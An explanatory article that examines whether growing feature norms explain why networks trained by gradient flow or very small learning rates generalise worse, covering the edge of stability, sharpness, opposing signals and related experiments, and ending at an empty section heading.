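# Feature-norm growth as an explanation of poor generalisation under gradient flow

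## What are gradient flow, the edge of stability and feature norm?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, each of which slightly reduces the network's error on a collection of examples. The aim is for the network to perform well on examples outside that collection too, which is called generalisation. Several groups of researchers have reported that networks generalise worse when the corrections are very small.

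Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, proposed that larger steps make training oscillate, and that this shrinks the feature norm, the size of the network's internal response to certain features. These features are large and easily learned, and they help on some training examples but hurt on others. Very small steps produce no oscillation, so on their account the feature norm keeps growing and the network relies too heavily on those features.

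### Gradient descent and gradient flow

The loss, written L(w), is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, averaged over the training examples, when its weights have the values w. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

Here t counts the steps, and η, the learning rate, scales their length. In the full-batch version, every step uses every training example. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) points out that practitioners hardly ever train this way. They use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Rosenfeld and Risteski used full-batch training for most of their experiments because it removes this randomness,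 making the effect of step size easier to see.

If η shrinks while the number of steps grows in proportion, the jagged path of the weights approaches a smooth curve. That curve is gradient flow, the solution of the differential equation

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Time along the curve corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by η, so 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 50 steps at 0.02 both reach time 1. Computers can't follow the curve exactly, so researchers approximate it with a numerical integrator such as the Runge–Kutta method, or by running gradient descent with a very small learning rate, as Rosenfeld and Risteski did.

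### The threshold 2/η

Whether a learning rate counts as small depends on how strongly the loss curves. Take a loss with a single weight x, L(x) = ½Sx², where S is the curvature and the minimum lies at x = 0. The gradient is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηSxₜ = (1 − ηS)xₜ

Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. When S is below 1/η, the factor is between 0 and 1, so x approaches zero from one side. When S is between 1/η and 2/η, the factor is between −1 and 0, so x crosses the minimum at every step but still lands closer each time. When S exceeds 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x crosses the minimum at every step and lands further away each time.

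At a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold 2/η is 20. Starting from x = 1, a curvature of 15 produces the sequence −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, which converges to zero, while a curvature of 25 produces −1.5, 2.25, −3.375, which diverges. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the threshold is 4,000, and a curvature of 25 multiplies x by 0.9875 at each step, so x shrinks slowly and steadily towards zero. Gradient flow has no threshold. Its solution here is x₀e^(−St), where x₀ is the starting value and S is the curvature, and this decays to zero without changing sign however large S is.

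A real network has thousands or billions of weights, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes these curvatures. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most strongly curved direction. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent acts along each eigenvector of the Hessian as it would on a separate one-weight problem, so it diverges if the curvature in even one direction exceeds 2/η. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a loss with curvatures of 20 and 1. Gradient descent converges at a learning rate of 0.09, where the threshold is about 22, and diverges at 0.11, where it is about 18.

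### The edge of stability

The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, and its sharpness changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness throughout training and found that it tends to rise for as long as it stays below 2/η. They named this progressive sharpening. In one experiment they trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as planes, birds and trucks. They chose a learning rate of 2/600, which puts the threshold at 600. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness climbed until the network classified 99% of the training images correctly, and it never reached the threshold. (That was with squared error as the loss. With cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classifiers, the sharpness fell again at the very end.)

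At the larger learning rate of 0.01, the same network's sharpness reached the threshold, now 200, partway through training. The weights began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, a little further each time, as in the quadratic example. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a true quadratic the swings would have grown without limit, but here training recovered. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over long stretches, and the sharpness hovered at 200 or slightly above. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability, and they found it in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a transformer, the architecture behind language models.

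To check what holds the sharpness down, they also trained at a learning rate of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started to climb and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300.

Gradient flow never enters this regime. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that 2/η grows without bound as η goes to zero, so the sharpness always stays below it. How small a finite η must be to approximate gradient flow depends on the network. For many networks, gradient descent stays close to the gradient-flow path until the sharpness reaches 2/η, and leaves it soon after. For these networks, gradient descent therefore stays close to the path to the end if η is below 2/λ, where λ is the highest sharpness on the path.

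λ can be very large for standard networks. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the threshold, gradient descent would need a learning rate under about 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, well into the edge of stability, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

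These figures help interpret the comparison on which the feature-norm proposal rests, because Rosenfeld and Risteski also trained a VGG on CIFAR-10, at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0005. If their network's sharpness peaked at a similar height, the run at the smaller rate never reached the edge of stability. However, their text gives the smaller rate as 0.0005, while the captions of four of the six plots give 0.005, for which the threshold would be only 400. A run at that rate could well have reached the edge of stability late in training.

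Progressive sharpening is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. Cohen and colleagues saw less of it in wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to nearly 10 and found that sharpness fell below its starting value at the low end. But they trained every run for the same 200,000 steps, so the slowest runs covered only the beginning of the path and their loss barely changed. In stochastic training, sharpness does not settle at a value predictable from the learning rate, although large steps and small batches keep it lower. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cautions that there is no definitive proof that large language models follow the same pattern, since their training is stochastic, usually passes over the data once and uses adaptive step sizes.

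Theory explains the plateau better than it explains the climb. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, attribute the plateau to the oscillation, which pushes the weights towards regions of lower curvature. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, can point to proofs about the climb in deep linear networks, but to no quantitative explanation of it that fits realistic networks.

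### Feature norm and parameter norm

A network processes an image in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last list before the output is the last hidden representation, written h(x) for an input x. A final linear layer, the readout, computes Wh(x) + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of offsets. The result is one score per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

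The feature norm of an input is the length of its last hidden representation, ‖h(x)‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, a representation with entries 3 and 4 has a feature norm of 5. Every input has its own feature norm, so the norm can be used to probe how strongly a network responds to a particular feature. To probe the response to sky, Rosenfeld and Risteski fed a network a plain block of sky blue and recorded the block's feature norm during training. Texture is harder to isolate, so for grass they used a real photograph with as much grass and as little else as they could find.

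A feature norm has no natural unit, and a value that is high for one network may be ordinary for another. Rosenfeld and Risteski plotted the average feature norm next to that of the sky block for comparison. *Mahalanobis++* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, divides feature norms by each model's average before comparing four image classifiers with the same architecture.

The parameter norm is the length of the vector of all the network's weights. Unlike the feature norm, it has one value for the whole network and doesn't depend on the input. The feature norm can therefore change while the parameter norm stays the same. For example, a layer with a single output, weights (1, 0) and input (0, 1) outputs 0. Rotating the weights to (0, 1) changes the output to 1 but leaves the length of the weight vector unchanged. *PLoP* (2025) found that in a small linear network, the norms of layer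 outputs grew during training because the weights became better aligned with their inputs, and not simply because the weights got larger.

The parameter norm and the feature norm may respond to the learning rate in opposite ways. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) compared networks after training at many learning rates. At rates low enough to match gradient flow, the final parameter norm was small and nearly constant, and above a critical rate it tended to rise. Rosenfeld and Risteski report that the feature norms of their probe images grew under the very small learning rate and slowly decayed under the larger one. These findings do not contradict each other because they concern different quantities, so a low parameter norm is not evidence that a network's response to sky has stayed small.

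### Spurious, weak and core features

A feature here is a property of the input that a network can use to predict the label. Suppose that of every 100 training photographs with a blue sky, 70 show planes and 30 show birds. The sky is then a weak feature, because it only partly predicts the label. The shape of the plane or bird is a core feature, which predicts the label in both training and testing.

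Whether the sky is also a spurious feature depends on the test. On new photographs from the same source, the rule "sky means plane" is still right for about 70 in every 100 pictures with sky. If the test photographs instead show planes parked in hangars and birds in flight, the rule is wrong nearly every time. The sky is then a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) formally defines spurious features as those whose distribution among images with a given label changes between training and test, while the distribution of core features stays the same.

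A network can therefore fail on new data of the same kind, or do well on that data but fail when conditions change (distribution shift). Reports that very small steps generalise worse mostly concern data of the same kind, where some reliance on the sky is reasonable. That reliance does harm only when the network gives the sky more weight than the 70-to-30 split justifies, and so labels a bird "plane" even though its beak is clearly visible. Under distribution shift, even a well-calibrated use of the sky leads to errors, and this can happen at any learning rate.

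## Do networks trained by gradient flow generalise worse?

Rosenfeld and Risteski set out to explain why networks trained with very small steps generalise worse, which presumes that they do. The most direct evidence comes from Matveev and colleagues, who trained small networks at many learning rates and compared them on ordinary test data. The rates that matched gradient flow never gave the best result, but in about half of the settings the largest rates didn't either.

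### One network, many learning rates

The basic network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 200 units each. Matveev and colleagues trained it full-batch on the first 5,000 images of either CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on the full test set. Within each setting, every run started from the same random weights and stopped when the training loss reached the same target.

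They first followed gradient flow with a Runge–Kutta integrator and recorded s_GF, the highest sharpness on the path before the loss reached its target. This gives a critical learning rate:

η_c = 2/s_GF

Gradient descent should never reach the edge of stability at learning rates below η_c. The experiments used 12 evenly spaced rates from a quarter of η_c to three times η_c, then more widely spaced rates until training diverged. Each setting took at least 20 runs, and some runs of the larger models lasted hundreds of hours.

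Below η_c, in what Matveev and colleagues call the flow-aligned regime, the final sharpness and parameter norm were both steady and nearly matched those of the gradient-flow solution. Above η_c, where the norm tends to rise, the sharpness fell roughly in line with 2/η. They saw the same trade-off in convolutional networks, a ResNet (a deep image classifier with shortcut connections), a vision transformer and networks trained on tables of housing and medical data. But when they widened the MNIST network without deepening it, the norm fell at first and then stayed flat. Another exception occurred when they made the starting weights ten times larger: the final norm was very high and fell as the learning rate rose.

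The critical rate also depends on how long training lasts. Sharpness tends to rise as the loss falls, so training to a lower loss usually raises s_GF and lowers η_c. A learning rate that is flow-aligned in a short run can therefore reach the edge of stability in a longer one.

The final weights of flow-aligned networks lay a considerable distance from those of the gradient-flow network, even though the sharpness and norm agreed. This may be because the basic network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero. Cohen and colleagues found that gradient descent on a similar ReLU network drifted away from the Runge–Kutta path from the start of training, which did not happen on networks with smooth units. Because the weights differ, it helps that Matveev and colleagues also marked gradient flow's own final values in their plots.

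### Where test loss was lowest

The flow-aligned runs did not have the lowest test loss in any setting. In about half of the 48 settings that Matveev and colleagues list, test loss fell as the learning rate rose past η_c, reached its lowest point at intermediate rates and then rose again. In the other half, it was lowest at the high end of the learning-rate range. They mark about a quarter of these classifications as inconclusive. The table shows some of the contrasts.

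| Network | Training images | Training loss | Rates with lowest test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5,000 from MNIST | Squared error | Intermediate |
| Basic | 5,000 from MNIST | Cross-entropy | Intermediate |
| Basic | 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | Squared error | Largest |
| Basic | 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Intermediate |
| Four or six hidden layers | 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | Squared error | Intermediate |
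| Two wider hidden layers | 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | Squared error | Largest |
| Vision transformer | 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Intermediate (inconclusive) |
| ResNet-20 | 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Largest (inconclusive) |

On CIFAR-10, changing the loss function or adding layers produced a U shape, but widening the layers did not. The exact stopping point mattered less. With squared error, the basic network gave a U at all four loss targets, from 0.1 down to 0.0001, on MNIST and no clear U at any of them on CIFAR-10. Matveev and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-10 setting from two more random starts and reached the same conclusion both times. Nearly all the other settings were run from only one random start, so some of the weaker U shapes could be noise.

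These conclusions are about test loss, not the share of images that a network misclassifies. Cross-entropy for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and 6.9 when p is 0.001, yet the network may misclassify the image in both cases. Test loss can therefore rise because a network becomes more overconfident in the same mistakes, even if it makes no new ones.

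The feature-norm proposal predicts the left-hand side of the U, where test loss improves once training starts to oscillate, but not, by itself, the right-hand side. If larger steps only curbed over-reliance on large features, there would be no obvious reason for the largest steps to increase test loss.

### A network with one training example

Matveev and colleagues reproduced the U in a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two inputs and has two weights:

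f(x) = w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂

The weights appear squared because the network has two layers that share them. New data follow the rule y = x₁ + x₂ plus random noise, so the ideal network has w₁² = w₂² = 1. The network trains on just one example, with x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 3 and y = 1. It fits that example perfectly whenever

0.5w₁² + 3w₂² = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, and the learning rate influences which pair training finds. Suppose both weights start at the same small value. Under gradient flow, each weight grows at a speed proportional to its own size multiplied by its input. The second input is six times the first, so w₂ grows exponentially at six times the rate of w₁. By the time w₂ is large enough to fit the example, w₁ is still close to zero. Training therefore ends close to the perfect fit with the lowest parameter norm.

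For a perfect fit, the sharpness is 4(x₁²w₁² + x₂²w₂²), which here equals w₁² + 36w₂². The expected loss on new data is

½[(w₁² − 1)² + (w₂² − 1)²] + ½

The final ½ comes from the noise, which no network can predict. These formulas give the following values for three perfect fits.

| Perfect fit | w₁² | w₂² | Sharpness | Expected test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest parameter norm | 0 | 0.33 | 12 | 1.22 |
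| Lowest test loss | 0.86 | 0.19 | 7.7 | 0.84 |
| Lowest sharpness | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.50 |

Except from rare starting points, gradient descent can't settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. At learning rates below about 0.17, this threshold is above 12, and gradient descent can reach the lowest-norm fit. At a rate of 0.26, the threshold is about 7.7, which rules out the lowest-norm fit and leads training close to the best fit. Larger rates push training past the best fit, towards the lowest sharpness, and the test loss rises again. In the experiments, training diverged before the test loss climbed back to the gradient-flow level, so every run that converged at the edge of stability had a lower test loss than gradient flow. Matveev and colleagues suggest that early divergence might also explain why some real networks show no U-shaped curve of test loss against learning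 rate.

Gradient flow makes this network depend entirely on its larger input, and bigger steps shift some of that dependence to the smaller input. This resembles the behaviour Rosenfeld and Risteski describe. But opposing signals require two groups of examples that pull a feature in opposite directions, and this network has only one training example. Gradient flow can therefore make a network depend too heavily on a large feature even without opposing signals.

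The ranking of the two extremes also changes with the task. The lowest-sharpness solution did worst in the regression problem, but it does better than the gradient flow solution in a second toy problem, where a linear classifier must separate points on a sphere from a point at its centre after seeing one example of each. Gradient flow favours a boundary halfway between the two examples. The solution with the lowest sharpness, among those of equal weight length, puts the boundary at the central point. If the space has many dimensions and new points on the sphere lie in nearly random directions, the halfway boundary misclassifies almost all of them, while the boundary at the centre misclassifies about half.

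### When are two runs comparable?

Researchers comparing a small learning rate with a large one have to decide when to stop each run. They can match the number of steps, the training time (η times the number of steps) or the training loss, and these choices can lead to very different conclusions.

The VGG that Cohen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 shows how much the choice of when to stop matters. Gradient flow reached 99% training accuracy at time 14.91, while the run at a learning rate of 0.16 took 329 steps, which is a time of about 53. If both runs stopped after 329 steps, the one following gradient flow at a rate of 0.0009, just small enough to avoid the edge of stability, would have covered only 2% of the gradient-flow path and barely begun to learn. If both stopped at time 14.91, gradient flow would be finished, but the run at 0.16 would have taken only 93 of its 329 steps. Of the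 three options, only matching by training loss or accuracy would compare two networks that have both learned the training set.

**Matching by steps** is useful for finding which learning rate gives the best network for a fixed amount of computation. It is a poor test of gradient flow, because a slow run may just be unfinished. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026), a paper on how networks learn features, compares learning rates this way. A convolutional network trained with full-batch gradient descent for 5,000 steps had a higher test error at a rate of 0.001 than at 0.003 or 0.005, whatever the size of the training set. But 5,000 steps at 0.001 give a training time of only 5, compared with 15 and 25 at the larger rates. On the larger training sets, test error was still falling when training stopped. The best rate also changed from 0.003 to 0.005 once the training set reached 10,000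 examples, which is consistent with larger sets needing more training than 5,000 steps allowed. Rosenfeld and Risteski used rates of 0.1 and 0.0005, so at equal step counts their slower run would cover one two-hundredth of the training time.

Matching two runs by training time works well for many networks until one run reaches the edge of stability, because until then both stay close to the gradient-flow path. After that, the comparison is unfair, because at equal times a run at the edge of stability has usually fitted the training data less closely. Matveev and colleagues found that below η_c, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/η, so the training time stayed about the same. Above η_c, increasing the learning rate reduced the number of steps by less, so the training time grew. If the data are noisy, the run at the edge of stability might do better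 on test data only because it has fitted less of the noise, as if it had been stopped early.

**Matching by training loss**, as Matveev and colleagues did, removes both of these problems but leaves the training times unequal. If feature norms simply grew with training time, the run with the larger learning rate would end with the larger norm. In the VGG example, the run at 0.16 has more than three times the training time of gradient flow, so it would be hard to attribute a smaller feature norm at the end of that run to shorter training.

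Matching networks by training loss is even harder with cross-entropy, because a network that already classifies its training images correctly can keep lowering this loss by scaling up its weights, without changing any predictions. Two networks with the same training loss may differ in how many training images they get right and in how confident they are about the rest. The target loss also matters. Matveev and colleagues stopped training the vision transformer on CIFAR-10 at a cross-entropy of 1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct class. That network was far from fitting its training data, so its result shows little about fully trained transformers.

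### How large and how general is the gap?

The gap is in the same direction across the settings that Matveev and colleagues tested, but most runs used 5,000 images and only a few used a full dataset. Dataset size can also change which learning rate works best. With cross-entropy, the basic network did best at intermediate rates when trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and at the largest rates when trained on all 50,000.

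Researchers have long reported a similar pattern in larger networks. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) cites four studies, published between 2002 and 2020, as evidence that networks trained with larger learning rates tend to generalise better. These studies are limited evidence about gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues point out that at least one of them, by Jastrzębski and colleagues, included no full-batch experiments. In stochastic training, a larger learning rate also amplifies the random variation between batches, so any benefit could come from that noise rather than from the oscillation seen in full-batch training.

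Cohen and colleagues' gradient-flow runs on standard networks don't settle the question either. They used the runs to study sharpness and training speed, and wrote that they did not know whether sharp solutions differ from less sharp ones in any important way. In later work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues found that most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow originates at the edge of stability. Two learning rates well below η_c should therefore produce similar networks, so a fair test needs rates on both sides of η_c.

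Gradient flow differs from better-performing methods in more than step size. Matveev and colleagues also tried Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales each update using information from past gradients. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, every solution it found, even at its smallest learning rates, had a lower test loss than the gradient-flow solution. With Muon, another recent optimiser, large learning rates made the test loss explode under cross-entropy.

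The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Matveev and colleagues classify each setting by where the lowest test loss occurs, and give no overall estimate of how much gradient flow reduces accuracy. The values of 1.22 and 0.84 in the one-example network illustrate a mechanism and can't be applied to image classifiers. A useful estimate would require training a standard network from several random starts at learning rates on both sides of η_c, matching the training loss, and reporting test accuracy.

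## How would a growing feature norm lead to over-reliance?

Rosenfeld and Risteski attribute any poorer generalisation under gradient flow to a small number of unusual training examples. These examples share a large feature, such as a bright blue sky, but have different labels, so a change to the weights that lowers the loss on some of them raises it on the others. They call this pattern opposing signals.

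### Finding opposing signals

To find opposing signals, Rosenfeld and Risteski train a network with full-batch gradient descent and record its loss on each training example. After a step, they pick out the examples whose loss rose or fell the most and sort them into groups by eye. Many of the same examples recur from step to step.

When Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the images that stood out formed pairs of groups that shared a feature but differed in class. In the first 60 steps, the shared feature was background colour, mainly sky blue, which appeared behind planes and other classes. From about step 110, the most prominent groups were images with a lot of red, which were either cars or something else. Wheels and headlights, which could mean a car or a truck, followed around step 2,750, and grass texture, which could mean a frog or another class, by about step 3,080.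 Within each pair, the loss on one group jumped while the loss on the other dropped, and on the next step they swapped. With random batches of 128 images, the paired groups still tended to move in opposite directions, but not at every step.

They found similar pairs in text when they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next word or symbol on web pages. After a colon, some passages start a new line, as in "Enter your email address:", while others continue with "the", as in "But to me it is obvious: the". A model that always predicts a new line after a colon does well on the first kind and badly on the second. To do well on both, it has to use the words before the colon.

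The method's weak point is the sorting by eye. Picking the examples whose loss changes most will produce one set where loss rises and one where it falls on any step where training overshoots, whatever the cause. The informative result is that the images within each set look alike. Rosenfeld and Risteski published unsorted samples from three kinds of network and several random starts so that readers can judge this for themselves. They consider the groupings immediately recognisable, "even if not totally objective", but say those from a vision transformer match human perception less clearly.

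They also decline to define "feature" or "outlier" exactly, because it is often unclear whether an image contains a feature, or how much of the feature makes the image an outlier. Their plots show twenty images per group, which is an arbitrary cutoff. In text they can sometimes define a group exactly, such as sequences that end in a colon followed by "the". But they also saw two groups swing in opposite directions when a small network learned a polynomial from evenly spaced points, none of which was unusual in itself. Opposing signals therefore depend on the network's internal representation as well as on the data. This makes the theory harder to test, since nobody can predict from the dataset alone which features should keep growing under gradient flow.

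### The argument, premise by premise

Rosenfeld and Risteski's conference poster presents the mechanism as their "current (incomplete) understanding". The mechanism and the steps that connect it to generalisation consist of eight premises in total.

1. The network first learns the class odds given sky. At the start of training it lacks the subtle features that distinguish birds from planes, but it already responds strongly to a large area of blue. If 70 of every 100 training images with sky show planes, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to give all of them a 70% probability of being a plane.

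2. The two groups' gradients then balance in a narrow valley. The planes pull the weights towards "sky means plane", and the other images with sky pull equally hard the other way. A small move in either direction greatly raises the loss on one group. Training continues along the valley floor, where the network learns more relevant features.

3. The valley sharpens. As training amplifies the signals that help prediction, it also amplifies the response to sky, which is partly useful. (Noise unrelated to the label would shrink instead.) The larger the response, the more a small change in the weights alters the predictions for every image with sky.

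4. Finite steps start to overshoot. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other. One step makes "plane" more likely for all images with sky, and the next makes it less likely. Most training images contain no sky, so the overall loss barely shows this at first.

5. The oscillation shrinks the feature. When the network leans too heavily on sky, the loss rises on the group that this hurts. That group's gradient grows while the other group's gradient shrinks, which pushes the network to downweight sky.

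6. Under gradient flow the oscillation never starts, so this push is missing and the response to sky keeps growing.

7. A larger response to sky means that the network relies on it more.

8. Relying on sky to that extent makes the network worse on new images.

### Why would oscillation shrink a feature?

The swings go both ways, so their effects on the response to sky could cancel out instead of making it smaller. When the probability of "plane" is too high, the birds have the larger gradient. One step later the probability is too low, and the planes have the larger gradient.

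A small example shows why they don't. Let h be the size of the network's response to sky, and let w be the readout weight that turns this response into evidence for "plane". For an image with sky, the probability of "plane" is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−hw))

With 70 planes for every 30 birds, the gradients of the average loss L are

∂L/∂w = h(p − 0.7)

∂L/∂h = w(p − 0.7)

The two groups balance when p is 0.7, or when hw is about 0.85. The curvature along w at this point is 0.21h². If h is 10, the curvature is 21, just above the threshold of 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. Gradient descent then makes w alternate between about 0.155 and 0.030, and the probability of "plane" alternates between about 82.5% and 57.5%.

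On the high side of the swing, the gradient for h is 0.155 × 0.125, or about 0.019, so gradient descent makes h smaller. On the low side it is 0.030 × (−0.125), or about −0.004, which makes h larger. The gradient on the high side is about five times as strong because changing h affects the output more when w is large. Over many steps, h falls towards about 9.76, where the curvature is back at 20 and the swings die out. Under gradient flow, training would stop at the balance point, where both gradients are zero, and h would stay at about 10.

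Nothing else in this example makes h grow, but Rosenfeld and Risteski argue that training a real network keeps amplifying it. With that growth, the oscillation would cap h at the value where 0.21h² equals 2/η. This cap would be about 9.76 at their larger learning rate of 0.1 and about 138 at 0.0005. The example therefore supports the idea that larger steps can limit a feature's size.

When h falls from 10 to 9.76, w rises slightly to compensate, so the network still gives an image with sky a 70% probability of showing a plane. The smaller feature norm therefore doesn't indicate that the network relies less on the feature.

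In a real network, shrinking the feature is also only one possible outcome. Rosenfeld and Risteski note that the growing swings can instead throw the weights into a different region of the loss, which they call catapulting. Oscillation can even bring a feature back after the network has downweighted it, and they point to an example around step 3,000 of their ResNet run. They suggest that this might help the network explore other solutions.

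### An experiment that switches oscillation off

Rosenfeld and Risteski mostly observed oscillation as it happened, but in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) intervened to stop it. They trained a small fully connected network with squared-error loss to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they split the run into two copies. One kept the same learning rate and stayed at the edge of stability. In the other, they halved the learning rate, which doubled the 2/η threshold and took training out of that regime until the sharpness reached the new threshold.

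Kwag and colleagues altered 50 training images to lie far from the average for their class, and mislabelled 50 typical ones. At equal training times, the copy at the edge of stability had the lower loss on both groups. The copy with the halved rate did better on typical, correctly labelled images and on ambiguous ones near the boundary between the classes.

The altered images also dominated the sharpest direction of the loss, and their combined gradient pointed almost exactly along it when the edge of stability began. Kwag and colleagues then moved the same number of images equally far from the class average in random directions instead of a shared one. The alignment collapsed, and most of the benefit from staying at the edge of stability disappeared. This supports Rosenfeld and Risteski's claim that a few unusual examples with a large shared feature can control the oscillation.

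The experiment is less informative about downweighting. Kwag and colleagues moved the cars and trucks in opposite directions and kept their labels correct, so the exaggerated feature helped on both classes and was not an opposing signal. They measured how quickly the network learned each group, not how strongly it responded to a feature or relied on it. Learning mislabelled images faster also does not obviously help on new data. Their tests of generalisation used a single random start, and the edge of stability helped in some cases and hurt in others, depending on which group dominated the sharpest direction.

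### From a larger norm to worse generalisation

Even if oscillation does shrink features, the argument also requires that feature norms keep growing under gradient flow and that a larger norm means more reliance. Rosenfeld and Risteski's feature-norm plots support the first claim, but the second need not hold. The readout's weights can shrink as the last hidden representation grows, and the parts of the representation that sky enlarges may have little effect on the choice between "plane" and "bird". A direct test of reliance would replace the sky in real photographs with another background and count how many predictions change. Rosenfeld and Risteski did not compare their two learning rates in this way.

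The other step in the argument is that the feature generalises badly. On ordinary test data, relying on sky does harm only if the network gives it more weight than the training odds justify. The balance between the two groups settles at exactly those odds, so it doesn't produce this error by itself. Something further has to happen once the network has learned more relevant features, such as beaks, which the argument leaves unspecified.

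Some opposing signals are also useful. Rosenfeld and Risteski point out that wheels and headlights help identify an image as a car or a truck, even though they don't distinguish between the two. A network that responded less to wheels might confuse trucks with frogs. Shrinking large features therefore helps only if it mostly affects the misleading ones, or if the network was relying on the useful ones too heavily.

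Rosenfeld and Risteski also connect their mechanism to why networks use spurious features. In images, they say, opposing signals match the usual picture of spurious correlations "surprisingly closely". They conjecture that whether a network stays balanced in the valley or diverges from it also determines whether it keeps using a spurious feature or has to find an alternative. This conjecture is much broader than the comparison with gradient flow, because spurious features can cause a network to make errors at any learning rate.

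### How strongly do Rosenfeld and Risteski make the claim?

The main text says only that if opposing signals are simple features that generalise worse, their growth "could help to explain" gradient flow's poor generalisation. Appendix C.3 of the arXiv version goes further, saying that the growing norms lead to over-reliance and that the failure to downweight opposing signals is "a likely cause" of the poor generalisation.

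Rosenfeld and Risteski kept both wordings in the version published at ICLR 2024, so the stronger one is not just a leftover from an early draft. The evidence presented with the stronger wording is a set of plots of the network's responses to probe images. These plots can show a norm growing, but not that the growth causes test errors. The main text's wording fits this evidence better because it leaves open whether the features generalise badly.

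Both versions also include a caveat that counts against the argument. Methods that reduce oscillation, such as smoothing the loss, sometimes improve generalisation, so Rosenfeld and Risteski conclude that oscillation "is not always advantageous". If oscillation were the main thing preventing over-reliance, removing it should usually do harm. They might reply that some of these methods limit the same features in another way. They suggest that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, may similarly reduce both the influence of opposing signals and the oscillation. But in that case a network could avoid over-reliance without oscillating, and a very small learning rate would not necessarily lead to over-reliance.

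Opposing signals clearly have a large influence on training, but Rosenfeld and Risteski do not know whether reducing that influence is necessary for better training or merely tends to coincide with it.

### Opposing gradients in language models

The colon example shows that at least some opposing signals occur in language models. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found opposition on a much larger scale. They trained models with between 14 million and 472 million parameters. In each one, the loss fell quickly for roughly the first 5,000 steps and then much more slowly. To find out why, they measured how far the changes in loss on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) cancelled out:

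D = 1 − |ΣΔℓᵢ| / Σ|Δℓᵢ|

Here Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i. If the loss falls by 3 on one token and rises by 2 on another, the net change is 1 out of a total movement of 5, so D is 0.8. If every token improves, D is 0.

As progress slowed, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, so the share of the movement that counted as overall progress fell tenfold, from 50% to 5%. The changes on individual tokens also became smaller, but this reduced progress only by a factor of about 1.5. The gradients for different tokens already conflicted strongly at the start, and they became almost completely opposed. Mircea and colleagues named this state zero-sum learning because the model can hardly improve on some tokens without getting worse on others.

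Mircea and colleagues cite Rosenfeld and Risteski but reject progressive sharpening as the explanation for their own results. The curvature in the direction of each training step peaked before the slowdown and then fell. The loss on individual tokens also changed almost in proportion to the size of the step, which would be unexpected if the steps were overshooting a narrow valley. These results show that strongly opposed gradients can occur without any sign of the oscillation that, on Rosenfeld and Risteski's account, shrinks features. They don't fully test for the edge of stability, which concerns the direction of greatest curvature rather than the direction of the step.

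Opposed gradients are also weak evidence for opposing signals. At any minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so they must cancel unless each one is zero. Some increase in opposition is therefore normal as training approaches a minimum, even without a large feature to cause it. To connect zero-sum learning with the feature-norm argument, researchers would need to show that large shared features, like the colon, account for much of the conflict between tokens. Mircea and colleagues did not look for such features, measure feature norms or train at learning rates small enough to approximate gradient flow.

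## Does the mathematics bear the argument out?

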